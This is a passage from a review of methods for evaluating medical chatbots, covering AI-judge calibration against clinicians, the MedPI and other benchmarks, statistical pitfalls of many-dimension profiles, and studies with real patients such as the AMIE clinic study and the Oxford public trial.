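The same clinicians can score all the dimensions in the same 200 consultations, but with MedPI's 105 dimensions they would have to make 21,000 judgments, which would take about 117 hours at 20 seconds each. A team without that much clinician time could use fewer dimensions or report some scores as unvalidated.

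Comparing chatbots requires a separate correction for each one, because a judge may favor some of them. If the 200 consultations are divided equally among four chatbots, each has only 50 human scores. At a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error for each chatbot is then about 0.05, even with the best weight.

### Choosing the consultations that people score

The simplest method is to draw a random sample of consultations for each chatbot. The sample should cover as many different cases as possible, since ten consultations about Ruth would mostly show how the judge scores her case. The clinicians should not see the AI scores or the chatbots' names, and Vatanparvar and colleagues hid both. At least two clinicians should score some of the same consultations, so that the team can compare how closely the judge agrees with the clinicians and how closely the clinicians agree with each other.

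A random sample may contain few dangerous consultations. Vatanparvar and colleagues therefore selected conversations from across the range of AI scores, giving priority to the highest and lowest. This is a good way to find where a judge fails, but the sample no longer represents all the conversations. Before using it to correct an average, the team has to weight each score group by its share of all the conversations.

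For example, suppose an AI judge flags 5% of 7,000 consultations as unsafe. Clinicians review 100 flagged and 100 unflagged consultations, chosen at random within each group. They find that 60 of the flagged ones and 4 of the unflagged ones are unsafe. The estimated share of unsafe consultations is:

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 4% = 6.8%

Dividing the 64 unsafe consultations by 200 would give 32%. The judge's figure of 5% is much closer, but the judge missed about 266 unsafe consultations, more than the 210 it correctly flagged. A team that had clinicians review only the flagged consultations would never find the missed ones. The estimate of 266 is rough because it rests on four consultations, so the team should review more unflagged ones before relying on the judge to screen for danger.

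The team should also decide how to draw the sample before looking at the results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* points out that most versions of the correction assume a fixed sampling plan. If clinicians keep adding consultations until a favorite chatbot comes out ahead, the usual margin of error no longer applies. A new judge model or prompt also requires new AI scores for the doubly scored consultations, because the old gaps were measured with a different judge.

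## Building a detailed capability profile

With AI judges, a team can score every conversation on as many dimensions as it likes. MedPI, which Fajardo and colleagues published in January 2026, uses 105. Scores on that many dimensions are useful to a developer only if each score is based on enough patients and measures something the others don't.

### How MedPI works

Fajardo and colleagues began with synthetic health records, which list each patient's diagnoses, medicines, test results and vital signs over time. They turned the events in each record into an AI patient's memories. Each memory has a date, an importance rating and a score for each of 27 emotions. When the chatbot asks a question, the AI patient recalls memories that fit it and the patient's current mood, so an anxious patient is more likely to recall a frightening event.

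The 366 patients are grouped by their reason for the visit and their aim. There are nine reasons, such as asthma or depression, and five aims, such as getting a diagnosis or advice about medication. Of the 45 possible combinations, 34 include patients, and 28 of those have 12 patients each.

The chatbot is told only the patient's name and the reason for the visit, so it has to find out what the patient wants from the consultation. In a published example, Eleanor Rutherford's reason is a seizure disorder, and she explains in her first answer that her seizures are getting more frequent and that she wants to discuss long-term treatments, including surgery. Consultations were short, with a median of 13 messages, counting both sides.

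AI judges then score the conversation in two steps. For each group of related dimensions, such as medication safety, a model writes a discussion among imagined experts. A separate model uses the transcript and this discussion to score each dimension from 1 (clearly deficient) to 4 (exemplary). Neither step includes the patient's record, so if Eleanor had an allergy that the chatbot never asked about, the judges could not detect the missed allergy.

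### What the profile showed

Of the nine models tested, OpenAI's scored highest in six of the seven broad areas, all but communication. Llama 3.3 did much worse than the others on medical competence and treatment. All nine models did fairly well on technical reliability, which includes not inventing facts and not contradicting earlier messages.

Scores on individual dimensions showed more specific weaknesses. The OpenAI and Grok models scored 20% or less on conciseness and avoiding repetition, and on managing questions and pacing turns. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 15% or less on all four dimensions of differential diagnosis (working out which diseases could explain the symptoms). The other models also did badly on these. Almost every model failed to explain the limits of screening tests, such as false positives.

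These percentages are easy to misread as exam marks because they put the lowest score, 1, at 0% and the highest, 4, at 100%. A 3 therefore becomes 67%. GPT-5 scored 60 to 70% on medical competence and on patient safety, which corresponds to an average of about 3 out of 4. A score of 15% corresponds to an average of less than 1.5.

The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. PatientAgentBench, a benchmark from July 2026, offers some evidence about the newer models. Its four best models passed on safety in 98 or 99% of conversations but on triage in only 76 to 88%. Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, so these do not show how much models have improved since MedPI.

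### The diagnosis scores rest on 24 patients

No MedPI conversation gets all 105 scores. The list of dimensions in the appendix shows that 46 apply to every visit and the rest only to visits with a particular aim:

| Aim of the visit | Dimensions for this aim only | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 16 | 24 |
| Treatment advice | 11 | 78 |
| Screening | 9 | 81 |
| Medication advice | 13 | 90 |
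| Lifestyle advice | 10 | 93 |

The four dimensions of differential diagnosis belong to the first row, so the most striking weakness in the study comes from only 24 patients, 12 with anxiety and 12 with depression. None of the patients with asthma, lupus or seizures wanted a diagnosis. Most models talked with each patient two or three times, but repeated conversations with the same patient add little information about other patients.

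Scores this close to the minimum probably reflect the design of these visits rather than chance. The chatbot already had the most obvious diagnosis, because it was told that the patient had come about anxiety or depression. To score well, it had to raise other explanations, such as an overactive thyroid, during the conversation, because the judges saw nothing else. Doctors often consider a disease without mentioning it to the patient. The AMIE studies avoided this problem by having both AMIE and the doctors list possible diagnoses on a form after the consultation.

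Fajardo and colleagues sensibly advise caution about using these models for diagnosis, but their results cannot show how well the models would identify the cause of chest pain or of Ruth's headache.

The range of patients is narrow in other ways. Two thirds are Asian and nearly half are 65 or older, while only 12% are between 35 and 64. Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge that the mix is partly unrealistic and recommend a new evaluation with suitable patients before any hospital uses such a model.

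### One family of judges

All of MedPI's judges were Gemini 2.5 models, and nobody has compared their scores with doctors' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest very low scores of the nine models evaluated. This may reflect better performance, but language models also tend to give higher scores to models from their own family. Adding judges from a second family would have shown whether that happened here.

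A different judge could also have raised or lowered every score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 language models score the same 977 school essays from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient judges' average scores were 219 points apart, although all 12 matched the human ranking of the essays about equally well. If medical judges differ as much, a stricter one could lower a safety score from 65% to 43% for the same conversations. MedPI's claim that GPT-5 falls well below what safe use requires therefore needs a check against doctors' scores. MedPI's comparisons between models depend less on the judge's strictness.

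*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that with a single judge, adding patient cases raises reliability only up to a ceiling. The ceiling depends on how much judges differ in which models they favor. If the real differences between models have a variance of 0.04 and judges' preferences have a variance of 0.01, reliability with one judge cannot exceed 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80.

This also affects PatientAgentBench, where the four best models scored between 4.16 and 4.25 out of 5. The margins of error, about 0.02, account for chance differences between patients but not for the choice of the two judges. On general chatbot benchmarks with a scale from 0 to 5, *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that differences between models had to reach 0.41 to 1.24 points to be distinguishable from noise. PatientAgentBench may be more precise than those benchmarks, but a 0.09-point difference is still a poor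 basis for choosing between its top four models.

MedPI publishes its transcripts, scores and judges' reasons, so another team could easily check the results by having doctors score a sample of the transcripts, without running new conversations.

### How other benchmarks compare

Four other benchmarks are meant to describe a chatbot's abilities in detail. One of them, *AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025), used a language model to pick out written exam questions about individual patients and turn each one into an AI patient. The chatbot talks with the patient, requests test results from a simulated member of staff and then answers the original exam question.

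| Benchmark | Cases | Criteria | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPI | 366 synthetic patients | 105 dimensions | No comparison of judges with doctors |
| PatientAgentBench | 1,200 synthetic patients | 102 criteria, combined into six scores | Eight clinicians scored parts of 75 conversations |
| *MedDialogRubrics* | 5,200 synthetic patients | Over 60,000, about 12 per patient | Three experts reviewed the criteria; 300 cases tested the judges |
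| AutoMedic | Suitable questions from six exam collections | Four scores | Four medical professionals reviewed 24 questions, 21 patient profiles and 30 conversations |
| *DischargeBench* | 320 cases from hospital records, 20 in each of 16 disease groups | Conversation quality, topics covered, patient's understanding and safety | Physicians tested the judge on all four measures and talked with 48 AI patients |

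The number of criteria is a poor measure of how detailed a profile is. MedDialogRubrics has by far the most, but they all concern what the chatbot should ask. The best of four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved only about a 52% match with the experts' key questions. Each criterion also belongs to one patient, so a team would have to sort the criteria into types, such as questions about family history, before reporting which types a chatbot tends to miss. PatientAgentBench instead applies the same 102 criteria to every conversation. According to Vatanparvar and colleagues, only 14% of HealthBench's criteria can be reused in this way.

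PatientAgentBench shows how useful even six separate scores can be. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on safety in 94% of conversations and on carrying out tasks correctly in 95%, but on triage in only 36%. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash passed on triage in 60%. The judges came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so favoritism toward their own companies' models cannot explain this gap between two Google models. In a typical failure, the chatbot processed a routine request, such as a prescription refill, without asking a patient with a complicated history how they were feeling.

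However, its scoring rule can make weaknesses look smaller. If a conversation gives the chatbot little chance to show an ability, the judges give it a 4 out of 5 for that ability. Vatanparvar and colleagues chose this rule so that every model has a comparable score on every dimension, and so that a 5 is reserved for handling something difficult. Suppose triage matters in 40 of 100 conversations and a chatbot averages 2 in those. The other 60 each count as a 4, so its overall average is 3.2, above the pass mark of 3. A chatbot that averages 4 when triage matters would get 4.0 overall, so the 2-point gap between the two chatbots shrinks to 0.8. Reporting the average for the 40 relevant conversations separately would show the full gap.

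A checklist can also produce score differences between patient groups that don't reflect how well the chatbot performed. In *DischargeBench*, models seemed to explain hospital stays better to surgical patients than to pregnant women or patients with infections. The difference came from a checklist item on whether the chatbot had discussed the patient's procedures. The item counted for every treated patient, including those who had only taken medicines and had no procedure to discuss. The team noticed the problem because a second measure, which tested what the AI patients had understood, did not show the same pattern.

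### Scores that overlap

Dimensions with different names can measure nearly the same thing. MedPI has separate dimensions for conciseness, for avoiding repetition, and for "relevance and brevity". Eight more are called "personalization", each applied to a different part of the advice. The OpenAI models scored badly on conciseness, repetition, managing questions and pacing turns, and all four low scores may have come from a tendency to write long messages with several questions in them. If so, a developer who counted four separate weaknesses would overestimate the problem, and correcting that tendency might raise all four scores.

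AutoMedic's efficiency score also depends on accuracy. The score is 100 divided by the chatbot's average number of words per turn, but a conversation that ends in a wrong answer counts as zero. If two chatbots both average 50 words per turn, but one answers 80% of the cases correctly and the other 40%, their efficiency scores are 1.6 and 0.8.

A chatbot's accuracy score falls if it does better on the written questions but no better in conversation. The score multiplies accuracy in conversation by the ratio of that accuracy to accuracy on the written questions. A chatbot that gets 60% right in conversation and 80% on the written questions scores 0.45, while one that gets 60% on both scores 0.60.

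The human check could not reveal much about these problems because the experts compared only two models. All four AutoMedic scores ranked the models as the experts did, but this would happen one time in 16 if each score ranked them at random.

Scores can also overlap because a rater's general impression of a person or text tends to influence their ratings of specific qualities. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920. In Ruth's consultation, the chatbot was sympathetic and explained ibuprofen in plain language. A rater who liked this might also give the chatbot a good score for medication safety and overlook that Ruth takes ramipril.

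The halo effect is hard to measure, because a good doctor may really be good at many things. Sunkavalli therefore measured how strongly scores for different writing skills correlated after accounting for essay quality and rater strictness. On one set of essays, this correlation was typically 0.19 for AI judges, and 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another set, it was typically 0.37 for AI judges, and 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. AI judges therefore did not seem worse than people, but an earlier calculation had suggested that they were, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. The study did not include medical examiners, who may differ from people who grade essays.

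*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) examined 12,000 judgments in which GPT-4o scored answers to general questions on five criteria. Scores for correctness, completeness and style all closely followed the same underlying factor, while safety scores were almost unrelated to it. This does not prove a halo effect, because better models may write answers that are both more correct and better written. Still, a developer could have learned little from comparing a model's correctness score with its style score.

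Scoring each dimension separately helps. When Sunkavalli had AI judges score one skill at a time instead of all five together, the typical leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time for the same reason. MedPI also scores each dimension separately, but the scoring model first reads a discussion in which imagined experts consider a whole group of dimensions. If those experts praise the chatbot's manner, this could affect every score in the group.

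### What 105 scores are worth

A simple formula shows how much overlap matters. If n scores have an average correlation of r with each other, they are as informative about a model's overall ability as this number of unrelated scores:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 105 scores have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, they are equivalent to 105 / (1 + 104 × 0.9) = 105 / 94.6, or about 1.1, independent scores. A single score could therefore provide nearly as much information about overall ability as all 105.

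A profile is meant to show differences between abilities, though, and even highly correlated scores can differ in a meaningful way if each one is precise enough. When two scores are equally spread out, educational testers use this formula:

reliability of a difference = (average reliability of the two scores − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

Suppose each score has a reliability of 0.95, which is very high:

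| Correlation between scores | 105 scores are worth | Reliability of the difference between two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.50 |

When the scores correlate at 0.5, the profile can still show real strengths and weaknesses, even though all 105 scores together measure overall ability only about as well as two uncorrelated scores would. At a correlation of 0.9, half of the variation in the gap between two scores is noise. Less precise scores add much more noise. If each score has a reliability of 0.80 and the correlation is 0.7, the gap has a reliability of only 0.33, so two-thirds of its variation is noise.

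Fajardo and colleagues do not report how strongly MedPI's dimensions are correlated, so nobody can yet say which row comes closest. Anyone could work it out from the published scores.

### False alarms

Chance findings become more common with every dimension a team adds. The 2025 AMIE study, which used 58 questions, had to correct for them. If a team compares two equally good versions of a chatbot on 105 dimensions at the usual 5% level, it should expect 105 × 0.05, or about five, significant differences. If the dimensions were unrelated, the chance of finding at least one would be over 99%. Comparing every pair among nine equally good models on the same dimensions would mean 3,780 tests and about 189 false positives.

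Overlap between dimensions does not change the expected number of false alarms, but it means they tend to occur together. If one version's messages are longer only because of which patients happened to be sampled, that version may score worse on conciseness, repetition and pacing at once. The three significant results can then seem to confirm each other even though they have the same chance cause.

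The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A difference on one of 105 dimensions would then count only if its p-value were below about 0.0005. This prevents most false alarms but can miss real weaknesses, which is a serious drawback when the dimension is medication safety. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the share of false alarms among the reported differences, which suits a developer looking for problems to investigate.

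A team can also repeat the test with new patients. Suppose the first round finds ten real differences and five false ones. If the team retests all 15, each false one has a 5% chance of appearing again, so usually none will. Most of the real ones should reappear if the second round is large enough.

Correcting for the number of comparisons can remove every apparent finding. Sunkavalli ranked AI judges by how well they agreed with people, then ranked them again after adjusting for strictness. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest of these changes was 0.029 on the agreement scale, and with so many pairs, chance alone could produce changes of up to 0.107.

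A pattern across many models is stronger evidence than one significant result, but it can also mislead. In PatientAgentBench, nine of ten models scored lowest on helpfulness with transgender women or transgender men, although the gaps were at most 0.19 points. These were two of five gender groups, so a single model would show this pattern by chance about 40% of the time, while nine or more of ten independent models would do so only about 0.2% of the time. But the models' results were not independent, because all ten were tested on the same 1,200 patients. A few difficult cases among the transgender patients could have lowered every model's score. Vatanparvar and colleagues call for clinicians to review the cases before anyone concludes that the models are biased. Running the same cases with only the patient's gender changed would be a more direct test.

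### Requirements for a usable profile

A capability profile needs enough cases in every cell. Twelve patients per cell are too few for a precise score, but giving each of MedPI's 34 cells 100 patients would take 3,400 patients, more than nine times as many as it has. A smaller team can report scores for larger groups instead. *DischargeBench* gave each of its 16 disease groups the same mix of five personalities, so it can compare 64 distrustful patients with 64 neutral ones. It found that GPT-5.5's distrustful patients understood much less than its neutral ones (0.53 versus 0.80). It has only four distrustful patients with lung disease, which is too few for a separate score.

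**Human checks on every dimension.** If two clinicians score 200 consultations on 12 dimensions, they make 4,800 judgments, which take about 27 hours at 20 seconds each, plus the time to read the transcripts. The sample has to include enough relevant consultations for each dimension. A random sample of 200 MedPI conversations would contain only about 13 diagnosis visits, so a team should sample each kind of visit separately. Agreement can differ greatly between dimensions. In *DischargeBench*, the judge's chance-corrected agreement with physicians was 0.60 on which topics the chatbot had covered but 0.41 on whether its statements were clinically appropriate. Agreement between physicians was 0.69 and 0.59, respectively.

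To show that a profile's dimensions are distinct, a team can calculate the correlations between their scores in a pilot study and merge dimensions that it cannot tell apart. It can also change one thing in a conversation and check which scores move. If it shortens the chatbot's messages without removing any medical content, the score for conciseness should rise and the score for medication safety should stay the same. If both rise, conciseness is influencing the judge's score for medication safety.

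Every score should have a margin of error, calculated with the patient as the unit, not the conversation. *DischargeBench* ran each case five times and averaged the results, then drew 10,000 random samples from its 320 cases to see how much the scores varied. Such a margin does not account for the choice of judge, so a team should also repeat part of the scoring with a judge from another company. It is better to leave a score blank than to report a precise number based on too few patients.

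PatientAgentBench generates new patients on demand, so each round of testing can use fresh cases and a developer cannot train a model on a fixed set of answers. Clinicians need to check samples of the new patients because the generator can combine incompatible details. About 2% of the 1,200 patients were impossible, such as a pregnant patient whose sex was male, and the team kept them to test whether the chatbots would detect the contradictions. Developers should test the old and new versions of a chatbot on the same new patients, or a change in difficulty will look like a change in ability.

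The judge should stay the same as well. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 as the judge, the same essays scored on average 133 points lower out of 1,000. Scoring 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect a change in strictness, though detecting the smallest of the five changes studied took about 100 essays.

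## Testing with real patients and members of the public

A synthetic patient has exactly the complaint its author gave it. Real patients may not know which of their problems matters most, or may be too embarrassed to mention it. They also have to decide afterwards whether to follow the chatbot's advice. Researchers can study these behaviors only with people who are ill, or at least with members of the public who have to decide for themselves.

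### What a script leaves out

The chief complaint is the main problem a patient brings to a doctor. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, describe how hard it can be to identify. A patient who feels "dizzy" may mean that the room seems to spin, that she is unsteady on her feet or that she is about to faint. They cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which the patient and the physician described the chief complaint differently in 32.6% of cases.

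Small changes in a question's wording can also matter. In another study they cite, 20 family physicians asked patients whether they had either "something else" or "anything else" to discuss. With "something else", fewer concerns went unaddressed than in the physicians' earlier visits, and the visits took no longer. An actor with a scenario pack would probably reveal the same facts in answer to either question, so the difference would not show up in a study with actors.

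Fear is also hard to script. An actor playing Ruth can say she is afraid of a brain tumor, but the chatbot's answer won't reassure or frighten her. Her role also ends with the consultation, so she can't show what a patient would do afterward. The real Ruth might understand that she needs a doctor today and still wait until Saturday, when her daughter can drive her. To learn whether patients follow advice, researchers have to contact them later or check their records.

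### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a large primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from April to November 2025. The preprint came out in March 2026, and *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the journal version in October.

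Patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss at the visit. The doctor or nurse practitioner who saw them received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a management plan, but only the researchers saw it.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled at the practice during the study | 1,452 |
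| Patients who agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Signed the consent form and started the chat | 114 |
| Finished the chat | 100 |
| Also attended the appointment and entered the analysis | 98 |

The analysis therefore covers fewer than 7% of the visits. Patients needed a single complaint that triage staff had judged not to be an emergency, English as their main language, and a computer, since the study did not allow phones. The team excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Recruitment was slow, and the payment rose from $25 to $50. About half of the 98 patients were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits to the practice. Older patients with long medication lists are harder to interview, so AMIE probably interviewed easier patients than the clinic's doctors usually see.

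Fourteen patients started the chat but did not finish it. Seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and the system failed for another five. The remaining two wanted to discuss concerns that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. Their charts listed a different reason for the visit, a mismatch that scenarios written for actors rarely include.

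### A physician watching every chat

One of seven internists watched each chat live, over a video call on which the patient shared their screen. The internist had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- There was an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation with AMIE caused the patient serious distress.
- The internist saw a potential for clinical harm.
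- The patient asked to stop.

After the chat, the internist talked with the patient on the same call and corrected any mistakes. The team paused recruitment after the first ten patients to review all the data, including the transcripts, then continued with the same protocol.

None of the 100 chats met the rules for stopping, though the true rate of such chats could still be as high as about 3%. The preprint reports that supervisors still made remarks to patients in three chats. One supervisor asked further questions to rule out a possible emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE after it placed a past operation in the future.

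Reports on the *Lancet* version give a higher number. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one conversation with a made-up statement and five with added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Six in 100 is compatible with a true rate of 3% to 13%.

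These six chats matter more than the absence of stops for anyone who wants to use AMIE without a supervisor. Most of the additions may have been minor, but one supervisor asked more questions to rule out an emergency, as a patient like Ruth would need, and the study did not count this as a safety event. A future study could count every remark that might have changed the patient's care, as well as every stop.

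According to Hits Radio, a doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious, a harm that an actor could not have suffered. In the same report, Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, says the study can't show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision. The researchers accept this and write that their evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

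### How good AMIE's diagnoses and plans were

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and decided on the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses had included it in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75% and first in 56%. In the video study with actors, AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases. The two studies used different versions of AMIE. Real complaints are also less clear-cut than scripted ones, and some clear up before anyone knows the cause.

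No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so it rested on a clinician's judgment. Many of these clinicians had read AMIE's list before the appointment, and if one of them adopted a suggestion from it, AMIE's answer would count as correct. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed. The difference does not prove that the list influenced the clinicians' diagnoses, because simple complaints that need no test may also be easier to diagnose. Still, the 46 confirmed cases are better evidence of AMIE's accuracy.

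A panel of eight internists compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those in the clinicians' notes. Three of them rated each case, and none rated a chat that they had supervised. To hide who had written what, the team cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and had Gemini 2.5 Pro put all the plans into one format. The raters guessed the author correctly in 59% of cases (±10 percentage points), so the blinding worked fairly well. These easy steps improve on the earlier studies, in which raters could recognize AMIE by its style.

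The raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only the conversation. Many of the clinicians had also read AMIE's transcript, so the comparison doesn't show how AMIE would do against clinicians who hadn't read it.

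Patients and raters assessed the conversations in some detail, answering questions from the same forms as in the 2025 study with actors. Raters gave AMIE unfavorable scores for how well it asked about family history in four cases, past illnesses in two and medication in one. Patients were generally positive but scored AMIE lower than the raters did. They were least convinced that it was honest and that what they told it would stay confidential.

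The study had no control group of patients who went to their appointment without the chat. Clinicians returned 60 surveys, and in 16 they said that they had not had a chance to read the transcript. In the other 44, clinicians described the transcript as helpful in 75% and said in 57% that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. These answers don't establish whether the changes improved care. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat, but the patients had also just spoken with a physician, which could have reassured them.

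The team also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the headline figures combine both models. With about 50 patients per model, a figure of 56% has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so only a very large difference between the models would have been detectable.

### The Oxford trial

Unlike the patients in Boston, who could rely on a doctor to interpret AMIE's suggestions, people who ask a chatbot at home have to decide for themselves what to do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people make that decision.

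Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In autumn 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each received up to two scenarios and had to imagine the symptoms were their own. The trial randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's.

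Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Their answer counted as correct on conditions if at least one they named was on the doctors' list. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, and later had GPT-4o play the participants.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
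| Simulated user with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Member of the public with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. People in all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when they were given the full scenario. But participants included a relevant condition in their final answer less than 35% of the time, so the larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned one. The chatbots contributed to this loss by suggesting an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and participants were poor at telling which were correct.

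Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's opening message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two participants described symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

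Tests without human participants did not predict these results. On MedQA questions about the same conditions, the chatbots sometimes scored over 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. Simulated users did better than real participants, and their results were far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did. When simulated users did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real participants typically did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, simulated users' scores were unrelated to those of real participants.

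These estimates are rough because each is based on ten scenarios, but even the most favorable values within their margins of error would make the simulation a poor guide. However, the simulated users all came from a single model with a short prompt. AI patients that forget things and misunderstand replies might predict human results better, and anyone who builds them could test this against the trial.

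### Objections to the Oxford trial

The most obvious objection is that the participants were not ill. They received £2.25 each and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, whereas a person with real chest pain would probably read the reply more carefully. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effects of urgency and stress. But the participants had a written list of their symptoms in front of them, which gave them an advantage over real patients. Someone frightened and in pain might leave out more symptoms than they did.

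The chatbots are also more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but doubt that this will necessarily help users. Much may depend on whether a chatbot interviews people before answering. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that doctors have always used history-taking to draw out the problem a patient cannot yet formulate. It cites an old outpatient study in which the referral letter and history alone led to the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 patients. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that laypeople value a chatbot that asks for context, even if the answer comes several turns later. Such a chatbot might have learned more from the Oxford participants, but it would still have had to make them understand which of its suggestions to act on.

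The format of the test may also affect the results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) raises this concern about a different study, which found that ChatGPT Health underestimated more than half of emergencies. In the Oxford trial, people and chatbots chose from the same five levels of care, so the format does not easily explain why people using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone. The scores for naming conditions are more open to this criticism. Wrong guesses were not penalised, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the chatbots listed more when they worked alone, the longer lists partly explain their score of 94.9%.

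The trial compared chatbots with search engines and websites, and no group consulted a doctor. Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *AI in primary care*, take the result to mean that chatbots are not yet ready to replace doctors, which may well be true but was not tested directly. The trial's clearest lesson is that a developer who had relied on exam questions or these simulated users would have expected the chatbots to help people far more than they did.

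### Randomized trials with patients

Unlike the Boston study, a randomized trial in China described by Sorin and Klang had a control group. Patients at two centers used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. It took their history and sent the specialist a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. The analysis covered 2,069 people. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average with PreA and 4.41 minutes without it. Patients and their companions rated ease of communication 3.99 out of 5 with PreA and 3.44 without it.

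The specialists saved 1.27 minutes per patient, but the patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot. A busy hospital may find this worthwhile. In the control group, the specialist's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so a paper questionnaire might have provided some of the same benefit. A third group that filled in a questionnaire would show how much the conversation itself contributed. Sorin and Klang also point out that shorter visits and better ratings don't show that the doctor understood the patient's main problem more accurately.

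Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a much larger study, in which 13,917 people in the US each reported their symptoms to one of five experimental chatbots, assigned at random. This design can show which way of interviewing works better with people's own symptoms. Since everyone used a chatbot, comparing the five groups cannot show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one.

Google is also running a nationwide randomized study of AI in virtual care with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. In August 2026, Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* still described it as ongoing.

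| Study | People | What it measured | How finely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | 98 patients, no control group | Safety stops, diagnoses, plans and experience | Many separate ratings of each conversation, but few patients with any one complaint |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 members of the public | Naming a condition and choosing a level of care | Two main scores for ten scenarios |
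| PreA trial | 2,069 patients and companions | Length of visits and quality of communication | Averages for the whole visit |
| *SymptomAI* | 13,917 people with their own symptoms | Symptom interviews and possible diagnoses | Comparison of five chatbots |

None of these studies comes close to the 105 dimensions of MedPI, although raters could still score saved transcripts in more detail.

### An order of testing

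The Oxford Internet Institute compares user testing of medical chatbots with clinical trials of new medicines. Drug trials expose more people to a drug only after it has passed a safer test, and chatbots can follow a similar order:

| Step | What it adds | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI patients and AI judges | Many cases, including rare dangers | The chatbot misses emergencies, or the AI patients and judges fail their own checks |
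| Patient actors and comparison doctors | Human conversation and a standard to compare with | The chatbot's advice is less safe than the doctors' on the same cases |
| Members of the public with written scenarios | Untrained users who make the decision | People choose care no better than they would without the chatbot |
| Clinic with live supervision | Real illness, unclear complaints and worry | A supervisor has to prevent serious harm, or corrections exceed a limit set in advance |
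| Randomized trial | Comparison with usual care | Independent monitors find more missed or delayed diagnoses with the chatbot |

The test with members of the public is essential for a chatbot that advises people at home, and all three chatbots in the Oxford study would have failed it. A chatbot that only prepares patients for an appointment may not need it, because a doctor will see them anyway. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes how AMIE moved from tests with actors to the supervised clinic and then to the trial with Included Health.

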